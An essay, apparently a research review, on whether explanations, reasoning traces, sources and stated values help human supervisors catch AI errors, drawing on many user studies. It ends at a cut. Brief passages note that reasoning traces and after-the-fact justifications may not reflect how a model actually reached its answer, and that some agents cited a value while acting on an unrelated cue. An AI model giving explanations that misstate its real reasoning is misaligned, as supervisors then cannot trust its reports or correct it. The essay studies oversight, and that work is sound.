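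The same caution applies to the claim that traces make people more likely to accept answers. The difference in c between the trace and two-sided groups is 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.26, so the true difference could be zero. The best-supported results are that people accepted more right answers with traces (15 points more than with the answer alone) and with one-sided justifications (14 points more), each give or take 13 points. Even these margins are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if all judgements were independent, when each person made eight.

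An experiment would need over 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in d′. Until someone runs one, we can say that some text was probably better than none on these problems, but we don't know which kind was best.

If the pattern is real, the choice between traces and two-sided explanations depends on how often the AI errs. Both groups were 60.4% accurate when half the AI's answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, and each group still accepted the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, two-sided explanations would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

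### Familiar problems and helpful traces

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

| Accuracy when participants | Answer only | One-sided | Two-sided | Summary | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
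| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure of themselves. The table supports that advice for people who might have solved the problem, but those who couldn't solve it did slightly better with traces. People who knew the solution scored only 61.5% with two-sided explanations. The list of possible mistakes could have made them doubt correct judgements, but the score may come from only 13 judgements, 8 of them correct, so it may be due to chance.

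After judging each answer, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They found one-sided justifications helpful 83% of the time and traces only 56.5% of the time, although the justifications came from a model that had played no part in finding the answer. (Traces may not show how a model reached its answer either.)

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, but only 36% of the time when they didn't. About 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones (calculated from the published percentages). An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign of an error, but people seem to have treated it as a strong one. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

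### Arguments for and against in fact-checking

An earlier test of two-sided explanations had a less favourable result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible, and half of them were true.

People checking claims were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and 74% with a one-sided explanation from ChatGPT. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the Wikipedia paragraphs. But ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, and on those its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs. Many readers said the explanations looked convincing, especially with quotations, even when the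 quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

People who read a two-sided explanation were misled less often by ChatGPT's mistakes, but they were also less accurate on claims where its one-sided explanation was right. Overall, they did no better than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs. One likely reason is that they saw only the two arguments and not ChatGPT's verdict. The verdict was right 78% of the time, so hiding it kept people from following it when it was right as well as when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues showed people the AI's answer as well as both arguments, so their experiment is closer to a supervisor's situation.

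A two-sided explanation is most useful when one of the arguments is visibly bad. For example, the argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons stated that Neptune has 14 known moons, "contradicting the claim". A careful reader can see that this fact supports the claim. When both arguments are fluent and free of such errors, the reader still needs some knowledge of the subject to choose between them.

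### Contradictions, inventions and omissions

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. The researchers gave a model 400 scenes, each combining an image with a short text, and had it reason step by step about whether the behaviour shown was acceptable. They left some pieces of reasoning clean and added one flaw to each of the others: a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

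| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean reasoning. Taking this into account, d′, which measures how well they separated flawed reasoning from clean, is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. A reader can find a contradiction from the text alone and an invented detail by comparing the text with the scene, but has to know what should be there to find a missing step.

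For the loan designed for people who have just started work, a reasoning trace that led to the refusal could describe income, debt and time in work accurately but leave out the purpose of the loan. A reader who checked each sentence would find no error, because the fault would be an omission. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six current models.

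People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who read reasoning without flaws. Those who noticed the flaw gave much lower ratings. Across the experiment, people who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them read less carefully, or finding errors may have made them agree less. Some of the missing steps may also have been so obvious that it was reasonable to ignore their absence.

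Outside an experiment, people might notice even fewer flaws, since nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error. The wording of that question could matter a lot. When Park and colleagues used AI models as checkers, the models found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the question listed the types of error. With both questions, they raised false alarms on 20% of the reasoning that had no errors. When asked specifically about missing premises, they found 90% of omissions, but false alarms rose to 50%. It would be easy to test whether a similar list helps human supervisors.

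### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in others. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, so the difference in error reporting would not have shown up in a questionnaire about trust.

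Park and colleagues say confident wording suppressed people's scrutiny. But the three percentages appear to include clean reasoning, because their average (46%) is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). If so, they mix correct reports of errors with false alarms. Confident wording may have made people worse at seeing errors, or only less willing to report them. Separate figures for clean and flawed reasoning in each tone would show which.

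### Long traces and clearer layouts

Real traces are harder to check than the short passages in these experiments. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people described traces as too long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of the argument when the model went back to correct itself. To find mistakes, some checked the initial plan, others checked the key assumptions, and one looked for signs of difficulty such as repeated thinking. They checked the reasoning against outside information, such as web search results, or against what they already knew.

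In the one direct test of a clearer layout for written reasoning, people who saw it did not judge solutions more accurately. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that breaks reasoning into labelled steps, such as "fact", "premise" and "partial result", and links each step to the ones it depends on. In an experiment, 80 people checked solutions to four mathematical word problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. Those who saw the new layout found the system easier to use and more useful, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw ordinary reasoning.

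That difference could easily be due to chance, and given the margin of error, any real benefit is probably at most about five points. The restructured reasoning was three times as long, because each step had to make sense by itself. The extra text may have offset any help from the labels and links.

Earlier research found that highlights in a model's reasoning can help people recognise right answers but can also make wrong ones persuasive, according to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026).

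### Explanations compared with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. The study asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system answered half of them correctly. Some answers came alone, some with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, and some with both. ChatGPT had written the explanations as one-sided justifications, after being asked why a given answer was correct.

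| AI's response | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

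Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. There is little sign that they helped people tell the two apart, since d′, which measures that ability, changed by only about one standard error. With sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers again, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

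Satisfaction had little to do with error detection. When answers came with explanations, people rated the justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

The questions were unusually deceptive, so explanations may work better on other material. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people accept right answers and recover from wrong ones on law-school admission questions.

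Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding about contradictions, though only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The cue also has limits, since most people accepted the answer even though a single division would have exposed the error.

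Sources seem to have helped partly because some people read them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a link got 37% of questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click and about 20% for people without links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on anything.

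The researchers had checked that the links were real and relevant. Unchecked links could do harm, because people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes in its review of earlier experiments.

### Explanations that cite the evidence

An explanation can also point to evidence that the reader already has. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. On these questions, the teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers were right 82% of the time.

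Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case with two AIs, one agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence and the other proposed a different answer at 80%. The team switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because they trusted its citation more.

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation to find out what makes one trustworthy. They checked how well each feature predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose that AI's answer. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Teams' choices were more closely linked to superficial features, such as quotation marks and words shared with the question. Grounding in the evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness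 and the team's choice.

That makes citing evidence a promising feature, but the study can't show that it causes better decisions. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, and systems that cite clues may also be better at trivia or may cite them mainly on easier questions. Explanations also played a small part in teams' discussions. A researcher who watched the recordings attributed 55% of teams' changes of answer to agreement between the AIs, 35% to the players' own knowledge and only 4% to explanations.

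Agreement was a less reliable guide when an AI made the same mistake as the team. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Two AIs that disagree provide something like a two-sided explanation, but people tended to side with the argument that matched what they already thought.

### Explaining a verdict or explaining uncertainty

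Another option is to explain why the AI might be unsure. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, one group read reasons for the AI's verdict that a claim was true or false, and another read reasons for its level of certainty. A third group saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Sun, Warren and colleagues developed the method for explaining certainty in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. It finds passages where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, and a language model then describes how these agreements and conflicts affect the score. All 208 participants could click to open two evidence documents, and they chose for each of eight claims whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

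| Participants saw | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People who read about uncertainty were a little more cautious, and people who read reasons for the verdict were a little less cautious, but these differences were not significant.

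Uncertainty explanations had little chance to help in this study because the researchers chose claims on which the AI was right equally often whether its certainty was high or low. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts would be sensible with most systems, but it couldn't improve accuracy here. An explanation of uncertainty can help people find errors only if the AI tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

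Some of the explanations were also confusing. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" that much. The uncertainty explanation correctly listed the headline as evidence against the claim, but also listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same headline as evidence for it. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory".

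Of the people who saw only the verdict and score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read about uncertainty. Those who read explanations separated right verdicts from wrong ones about as well despite reading less of the evidence, so the explanations may have served as usable summaries. But the researchers had edited the explanations for quality, and people could open the documents with one click when an explanation looked wrong.

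## Stated values as explanations

A language model can write a justification for any answer, including one it had no part in producing. Some software agents, by contrast, store their goals and preferences explicitly and use them to make choices, so a program can generate an explanation directly from the choice procedure. That explanation includes what the agent preferred and sometimes the priority behind the preference.

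### Deriving a value from a choice

The method draws on the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle, who says people give three kinds of reasons for their actions: desires, beliefs and valuings. Belief-desire-intention agents already have goals and beliefs. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) adds valuings. It builds on a model from *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) in which an agent chooses between plans according to a user's values.

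The agent's plans form a tree. A goal such as getting coffee branches into options, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can use it. Suppose the agent selects option s. To explain this, the program collects

- the condition that made s possible,
- the failed condition of every option that was unavailable, and
- a valuing, "s preferred to o", for every option o that was available but not selected.

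In Winikoff and colleagues' version of the coffee example, an academic called Jo ranks good coffee above saving money, and saving money above a short walk. Ann is out of her office.

| Option | Condition | Condition met? | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Yes | Bad | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | No | Good | Free |
| Shop | Jo has money | Yes | Very good | High |

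The procedure drops Ann's office and compares the other two options. The shop has better coffee, so cost and distance do not affect the choice. The explanation is that Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and Jo prefers the shop to the kitchen. Because the table also records the quality of each option, the program can add that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If the agent had chosen the kitchen because other factors outweighed quality, the program could report that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

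An explanation built this way is faithful as far as conditions and stored priorities go. But from a valuing without attributes, the supervisor can learn only which available alternatives the agent didn't take. In the version Winikoff published in 2026, the program adds "shop preferred to kitchen" whenever the kitchen was available and the agent went to the shop. An agent that chose between the two by tossing a coin would get the same explanation.

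Agents built on language models usually have no stored ranking of values that an explanation could report. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes web agents whose instructions included a human value. Some cited the value but then acted on a generic cue. For example, they clicked on discounts in the name of "universalism", which normally means concern for everyone's welfare.

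### Do people like valuings?

Winikoff and colleagues tested the coffee explanations in a survey of 109 people. Each person learned which coffee the agent had fetched and ranked five explanations of the choice. The two ranked highest were a concrete comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop", and a combination of a valuing with the relevant beliefs. Explanations made of beliefs alone, or of a goal and beliefs, ranked lower. An abstract valuing, "This is the best possible coffee available", generally came last, except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where it was a good explanation. People seem to want to know what the agent compared, and don't seem to like an explanation just because it includes a value.

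*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) describes in more detail a follow-up survey about a phone assistant called SAM. SAM unexpectedly buys a bus ticket for a user who normally walks or cycles home. In the longest explanation, SAM says that no bicycle was available, there was money, the bus was quicker than walking "and I believe that is the most important factor for you", SAM needed a ticket to let the user take the bus, and SAM wanted to make the bus possible. The other four explanations leave out some of these parts.

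People most preferred the explanation that contained only beliefs and valuings. Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Including a link between actions, such as needing a ticket to take the bus, reduced the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation contained one, so its length may have caused the reduction.

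SAM's explanation contains a claim about the user's priorities, which the user is ideally placed to check. Someone who walks home for the exercise would see at once that SAM had guessed wrong. The survey asked whether each explanation was believable, comprehensible and a valid account of the software's behaviour, but not whether SAM should have bought the ticket. To measure trust, it asked people how much they agreed with the sentence "I trust SAM because it can provide me a relevant explanation for its actions", which assumes that explanations are a reason for trust. Both surveys measured which explanations people like to read, and neither included decisions that the researchers had designed to be wrong.

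### Answering "why this and not that?"

Full explanations can be long. In the staff-card example from the same coffee scenario, the answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts. Winikoff's 2026 paper shortens it by answering a contrastive question: why your own card *instead of a colleague's*? This answer omits anything that applies equally to both cards, including the wish for kitchen coffee and Ann's absence. The two remaining parts are that the agent has its own card and that it prefers using it. On 1,000 randomly generated plan trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

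Winikoff then tested both kinds of answer on people. After exclusions, 104 participants judged six actions, three by a pancake-making robot and three by search-and-rescue drones. Each saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drones, compared with between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. Both differences were significant. With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, not detectably different from those of either other group.

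Participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. Contrastive explanations produced more confidence than full ones in two of the six scenarios. In two others, people given no explanation were more confident than those given a full explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may lower trust and confidence.

This question comes closer to a supervisor's job than a preference ranking does, but every action in the study was sensible. The robot mixed batter by hand because it had no mixer, and flipped a pancake with a spatula when the first side was ready. A participant who approved everything would have been right every time. Confidence here is therefore something like a hit rate without a matching false acceptance rate, so higher confidence might simply mean that participants were more credulous.

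The study doesn't test stated values either, because the robot and drones explained all six actions only through goals and beliefs.

One scenario also shows that a short explanation can omit useful information. A drone with a low battery moves towards a charging station instead of guiding a responder. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation, which answers why the drone didn't charge immediately, includes only the fact that it wasn't at the charging station yet. A supervisor deciding whether the detour was justified would want to know the battery level. Participants preferred the full explanation in this case, though trust in the drones across all three scenarios was higher in the contrastive group. Winikoff advises letting the user specify the alternative, because a contrastive answer to a question the user didn't ask can leave out the main reason.

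### Claims of honesty, transparency and fairness

In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 participants to estimate the calories in dishes from around the world over 15 rounds. In each round, participants saw a photo of a dish and picked one of four calorie counts. An AI assistant then picked one and explained its answer. The AI was wrong in four rounds, the same four for everyone. Participants ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate better than they could, and chose whose answer to submit. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. After seeing the correct answer, participants could adjust a trust meter that ran from 0 to 100.

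Each of the four groups had 40 people. The baseline explanation gave the data source, the estimated total and the chosen answer. The other three opened by naming a principle, for example "I think it is important to be honest", and then gave different information:

- **Honesty** explanations described how unsure the AI was and what its confidence score meant.
- **Transparency** explanations described how it had reached the answer, with pictures of how well the dish matched others.
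- **Fairness** explanations described possible bias. For one curry, the assistant disclosed that the people who had labelled the ingredients all came from Western countries, that none of them was a chef, and that they disagreed about one item.

The AI gave fairness as its reason for telling people about its data, but fairness didn't lead it to choose 750 calories over another number. Values in this sense differ from Jo's ranking of quality above cost. The experiment therefore tests whether a claim to good character, together with the information that comes with it, helps people decide when to rely on an AI.

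Mehrotra and colleagues scored each round by comparing whose answer was closer to the truth, who the participant believed was better, and whose answer the participant submitted.

| Trust category | What happened in the round |
|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | The participant submitted the answer of whoever they believed to be better, and it was at least as close as the other |
| Over-trust | They believed in the AI and submitted its answer, but their own was closer |
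| Under-trust | They believed in themselves and submitted their own answer, but the AI's was closer |
| Inconsistency with a good outcome | They went against their own belief, and the answer was at least as close as the other |
| Inconsistency with a bad outcome | They went against their own belief, and the other answer was closer |

When both picked the same number, the round counted as a tie and no choice could be wrong. The last column below is the sum of appropriate trust and inconsistency with a good outcome, which is the share of rounds in which people submitted an answer at least as good as the alternative.

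| Group | Appropriate | Over-trust | Under-trust | Inconsistent, good | Inconsistent, bad | At least as good an answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 7.8% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 6.8% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 77.0% |

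Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that explanations about possible bias fostered appropriate trust. By their definition of appropriate trust, these fairness explanations raised it by 13 percentage points over the baseline (p < 0.001), while the honesty and transparency explanations made no detectable difference.

### What the fairness result shows

Most of the 13-point gain comes from rounds that would have ended well anyway. The share of rounds in which people went against their stated belief about whose answer was better, but still had a good outcome, fell by 11 points. The share in which they submitted an answer at least as good as the alternative rose by 2.5 points. With 600 rounds per group, the margin of error on that difference is about five points, and it is larger if we account for each person playing 15 rounds. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people acted on their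 stated beliefs more often, but almost no evidence that this led them to submit better answers.

The tick box may have contributed. Leaving it blank counted as believing in oneself, so a participant who didn't bother to tick it and then submitted the AI's answer was recorded as inconsistent. Anything that made people tick the box more reliably would have raised measured appropriate trust without changing their decisions. Some inconsistency was also deliberate. One participant, who like the others was competing for gift vouchers, described claiming to trust the AI and then not following it, to see what would happen.

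The pattern of mistakes also gives reason for doubt. Compared with the baseline, under-trust fell by 3.5 points and over-trust rose by 3.8, nearly offsetting each other. Neither change was significant, but together they look more like a general shift towards trusting the AI than better judgement of when it was right. Mehrotra and colleagues say the fairness explanations worked by increasing trust, which is odd for a warning about bias. One participant reasoned that if the AI admitted its dataset was biased, it must be "more trustworthy than my common sense". The AI was right in 11 of the 15 rounds, so relying on it more would usually have helped, but the same shift could have done harm if the AI had usually been wrong.

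The design also can't separate the effect of naming a value from the effect of the added information. The fairness group saw the word "fair", details about the data and more than twice as many words as the baseline group. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because the honesty and transparency explanations were about as long and had no similar effect. Those explanations also named a principle, so naming just any principle isn't enough. The details about bias are the most plausible cause, but the word "fair" may have had an effect that "honest" and "transparent" did not. Mehrotra and colleagues add that the fairness texts may have been slightly more technical.

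An experiment with four groups would separate the effect of the claim of fairness from the effect of the details about bias. One group would see the claim, one the details, one both and one neither. If the details worked just as well without the claim, designers could leave the claim out.

### Honesty and trust after mistakes

The honesty explanations didn't detectably improve appropriate trust, but they raised people's ratings on the trust meter. According to the published model, ratings were about 8 points higher than in the baseline group after a wrong answer and about 3 points higher after a right one. One participant who trusted the assistant noted that it "mostly talks about being honest".

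This cushioning isn't necessarily bad, because the AI was no less accurate in general after a mistake than before it, and a steep drop in trust may be an overreaction. But although people in the honesty group trusted the AI more, they submitted an answer at least as good as the alternative in 71.8% of rounds, slightly less often than the baseline group. Asking people which explanations they found useful would not have identified the fairness group, because average helpfulness ratings were between 6.3 and 6.7 out of 10 in all four groups.

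### Telling people about an AI's limitations

If the details about bias produced the fairness effect, disclosing an AI's weaknesses might help without any mention of values. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the AI. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

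The five groups differed in what they learned beforehand. One saw no examples, and three saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot.

As in the calorie experiment, people who heard about a weakness showed more trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust in individual predictions was 0.73, compared with 0.67 in the group without examples. Their trust did not differ detectably from that of the three groups that saw examples, so part of the increase may come from getting extra information of any kind. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for how trusting people had been at the start.

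Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance. They used six measures of performance, and calibration differed significantly between the limitation group and the group without examples on three of them. Calibration didn't improve as people saw more cases.

Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust in individual predictions, compared with about 3% for the information they had learned beforehand. Much of that gap could arise because the AI did better on some sets than on others. If everyone had given a trust rating of 0.7 without looking at the images, some people's ratings would still have been close to the AI's performance and others far from it, depending only on their set. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were 6.4% and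 5.4%, so the cases and the information had about equal influence.

Participants in this study did not have to accept or reject predictions, so it is unclear whether the disclosure would have helped them catch mistakes. It may not have helped much, because the warning about rotation and blur applied equally to all 15 images and gave people no way to tell the bad predictions from the good ones. The fairness explanations in the calorie experiment were more specific, since they identified the ingredient that the labellers had disagreed about.

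Other kinds of warning have reduced reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person test of three measures, including a permanent disclaimer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Expressing doubt about an answer may make people cautious, while describing a system's weaknesses in detail may make its designers look competent. That would explain why disclosure sometimes raises trust and sometimes lowers it, but no experiment cited here compared the two directly.

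### Wrong priorities and wrong facts

None of these studies separated errors of priority from errors of fact, so the case for stated values still rests mainly on examples like the refused loan, where the stated value could reveal the wrong priority but not the misread income. The coffee example adds some complications. Imagine that an assistant now chooses coffee on Jo's behalf, and that Jo's own ranking is the standard for a sound decision. (Where people disagree about the ranking, someone has to settle on a standard first.)

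Suppose the assistant has the right ranking but has wrongly recorded that Ann is out. It sends Jo to the shop when it should have sent Jo to Ann's office, where the coffee is good and free. Jo only wants to avoid the bad coffee and, beyond that, to save money. If Jo has just passed Ann in the corridor, Jo can spot the error from the stated belief that Ann is out, but not from the statement that good coffee matters most, which is true. A list of bare valuings would contain only a faint clue, since it would compare the shop with the kitchen and omit Ann's office. The program lists only options that it recorded as available.

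An explanation that compares the options includes some of the facts behind the decision. If the assistant has wrongly recorded the kitchen coffee as very good, it may send Jo there and explain that the kitchen has the best quality. Jo can correct that after one sip. If the assistant explains only that quality matters most, Jo will agree and keep getting bad coffee. A concrete comparison is therefore easier to check than an abstract value, and people in the coffee survey also preferred it.

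A ranking can hide faulty priorities too. Jo can't tell from "cheaper and closer" how much quality the assistant would give up to save money, so a sensible trade-off and an absurd one can have the same explanation. The ranking can also leave out a value. If Jo is boycotting the shop and the assistant has no record of it, the stated ranking of quality, cost and distance will look reasonable. Jo has to notice the omission, and readers in Park and colleagues' experiment found omissions much harder to notice than contradictions.

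An experiment could test this reasoning with the explanations Winikoff and colleagues already have. Researchers would show people a mix of sound decisions, decisions based on a wrong fact and decisions based on a wrong priority, and explain them with beliefs, stated priorities or both. They would then calculate the false acceptance rate separately for each kind of error. If the reasoning is right, showing beliefs should lower the rate for wrong facts, and showing stated priorities should lower it for wrong priorities. Researchers could also track the hit rate, because people who see a priority they dislike might start rejecting sound decisions.

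## Decisions on which people's values differ

Jo's own ranking can settle which coffee is right, because only Jo has to drink it. When two patients need the last intensive care bed, no comparable ranking settles who should get it. One doctor may favour the younger patient and another the patient with small children, even if both have thought hard about it. To calculate the hit rate (H) and the false acceptance rate (F), someone still has to label each decision as sound or unsound, and the standard they choose can determine the result.

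Suppose an AI makes 40 decisions about beds, and a supervisor accepts exactly those that fit the supervisor's own values.

| | Sound by the supervisor's values | Unsound by the supervisor's values |
|---|---|---|
| Sound by the hospital's guideline | 24 | 6 |
| Unsound by the hospital's guideline | 6 | 4 |

The supervisor's 40 answers are perfect when scored against their own values, with an H of 100% and an F of 0%. Scored against the guideline, the same answers have an H of 80%, an F of 60% and a d′ of only about 0.6.

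### Four possible standards

Researchers can use a supervisor's own prior values as the standard. They ask what matters to the supervisor, then check whether the supervisor accepts the decisions that fit. But people may have no settled view until they face a case, and a supervisor who accepts a decision that fits their prejudice is counted as correct. Every change of mind also counts as an error, even when an explanation gave the supervisor a good reason to change.

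A professional guideline is public, and an organisation can hold people to it, but it has gaps. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, imagine a triage guideline that favours younger patients over older ones and fit patients over unfit ones. That guideline doesn't specify who gets a bed when a fit older patient and an unfit younger one both need it.

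A panel of judges can fill such gaps and show how much its members disagree. But if researchers reduce the panel's views to a majority or an average, they may score something as an error even though nearly half the panel thought it was right.

**Consistency across cases.** Researchers could show pairs of decisions that differ only in something the supervisor considers irrelevant, such as marital status, and count how often the supervisor accepts one and rejects the other. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a supervisor could pass it by accepting every decision or by applying the same prejudice every time. The triage and firefighting experiments described next used versions of the first three standards, but not this one.

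### Triage with too few beds

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) simulated a hospital during a pandemic. Seven health professionals sent each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, while new patients kept arriving and beds ran out. They did this once alone and then with an AI agent in three team designs, although one person missed the second design.

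| Team design | Who decides | What the agent explains |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The professional | Its confidence, the factors behind its advice, and why it didn't advise the alternative |
| Divided work | The agent takes routine patients and leaves difficult ones to the professional, who can change the division | Why it divided the patients as it did, and the factors behind its own decisions |
| Autonomous | The agent, using preferences the professional stated earlier | The main factors behind each decision |

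The professionals made little use of the explanations, mostly because they had no time. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. Yet they later rated the explanations as neutral to fairly useful.

Many participants changed their decision when the agent's advice differed from it, because they thought the advice represented what doctors in general would do. One thought that "all those other doctors probably know best", and another felt free to ignore the explanations for the same reason. The researchers had actually built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts, who had sorted the patients without any limit on beds. An explanation of where the advice came from might have been more useful than one that listed the factors behind it.

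With divided work, the professionals said they trusted the agent's decisions, one of them because the decisions were based on the professional's own stated values. That was only partly true, because the researchers chose how much weight each preference carried. The agent gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each preference the professional had stated about age, profession, gender and family, and sent anyone with at least 2.5 points to intensive care if a bed was free. If a professional had a preference on all four, an averagely ill patient who fitted three of them scored 2.5 and qualified for intensive care, while a severely ill patient who fitted none scored 2 and went to the ward. Someone who says that parents should have some priority has not agreed to that outcome.

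### Feeling in control and being in control

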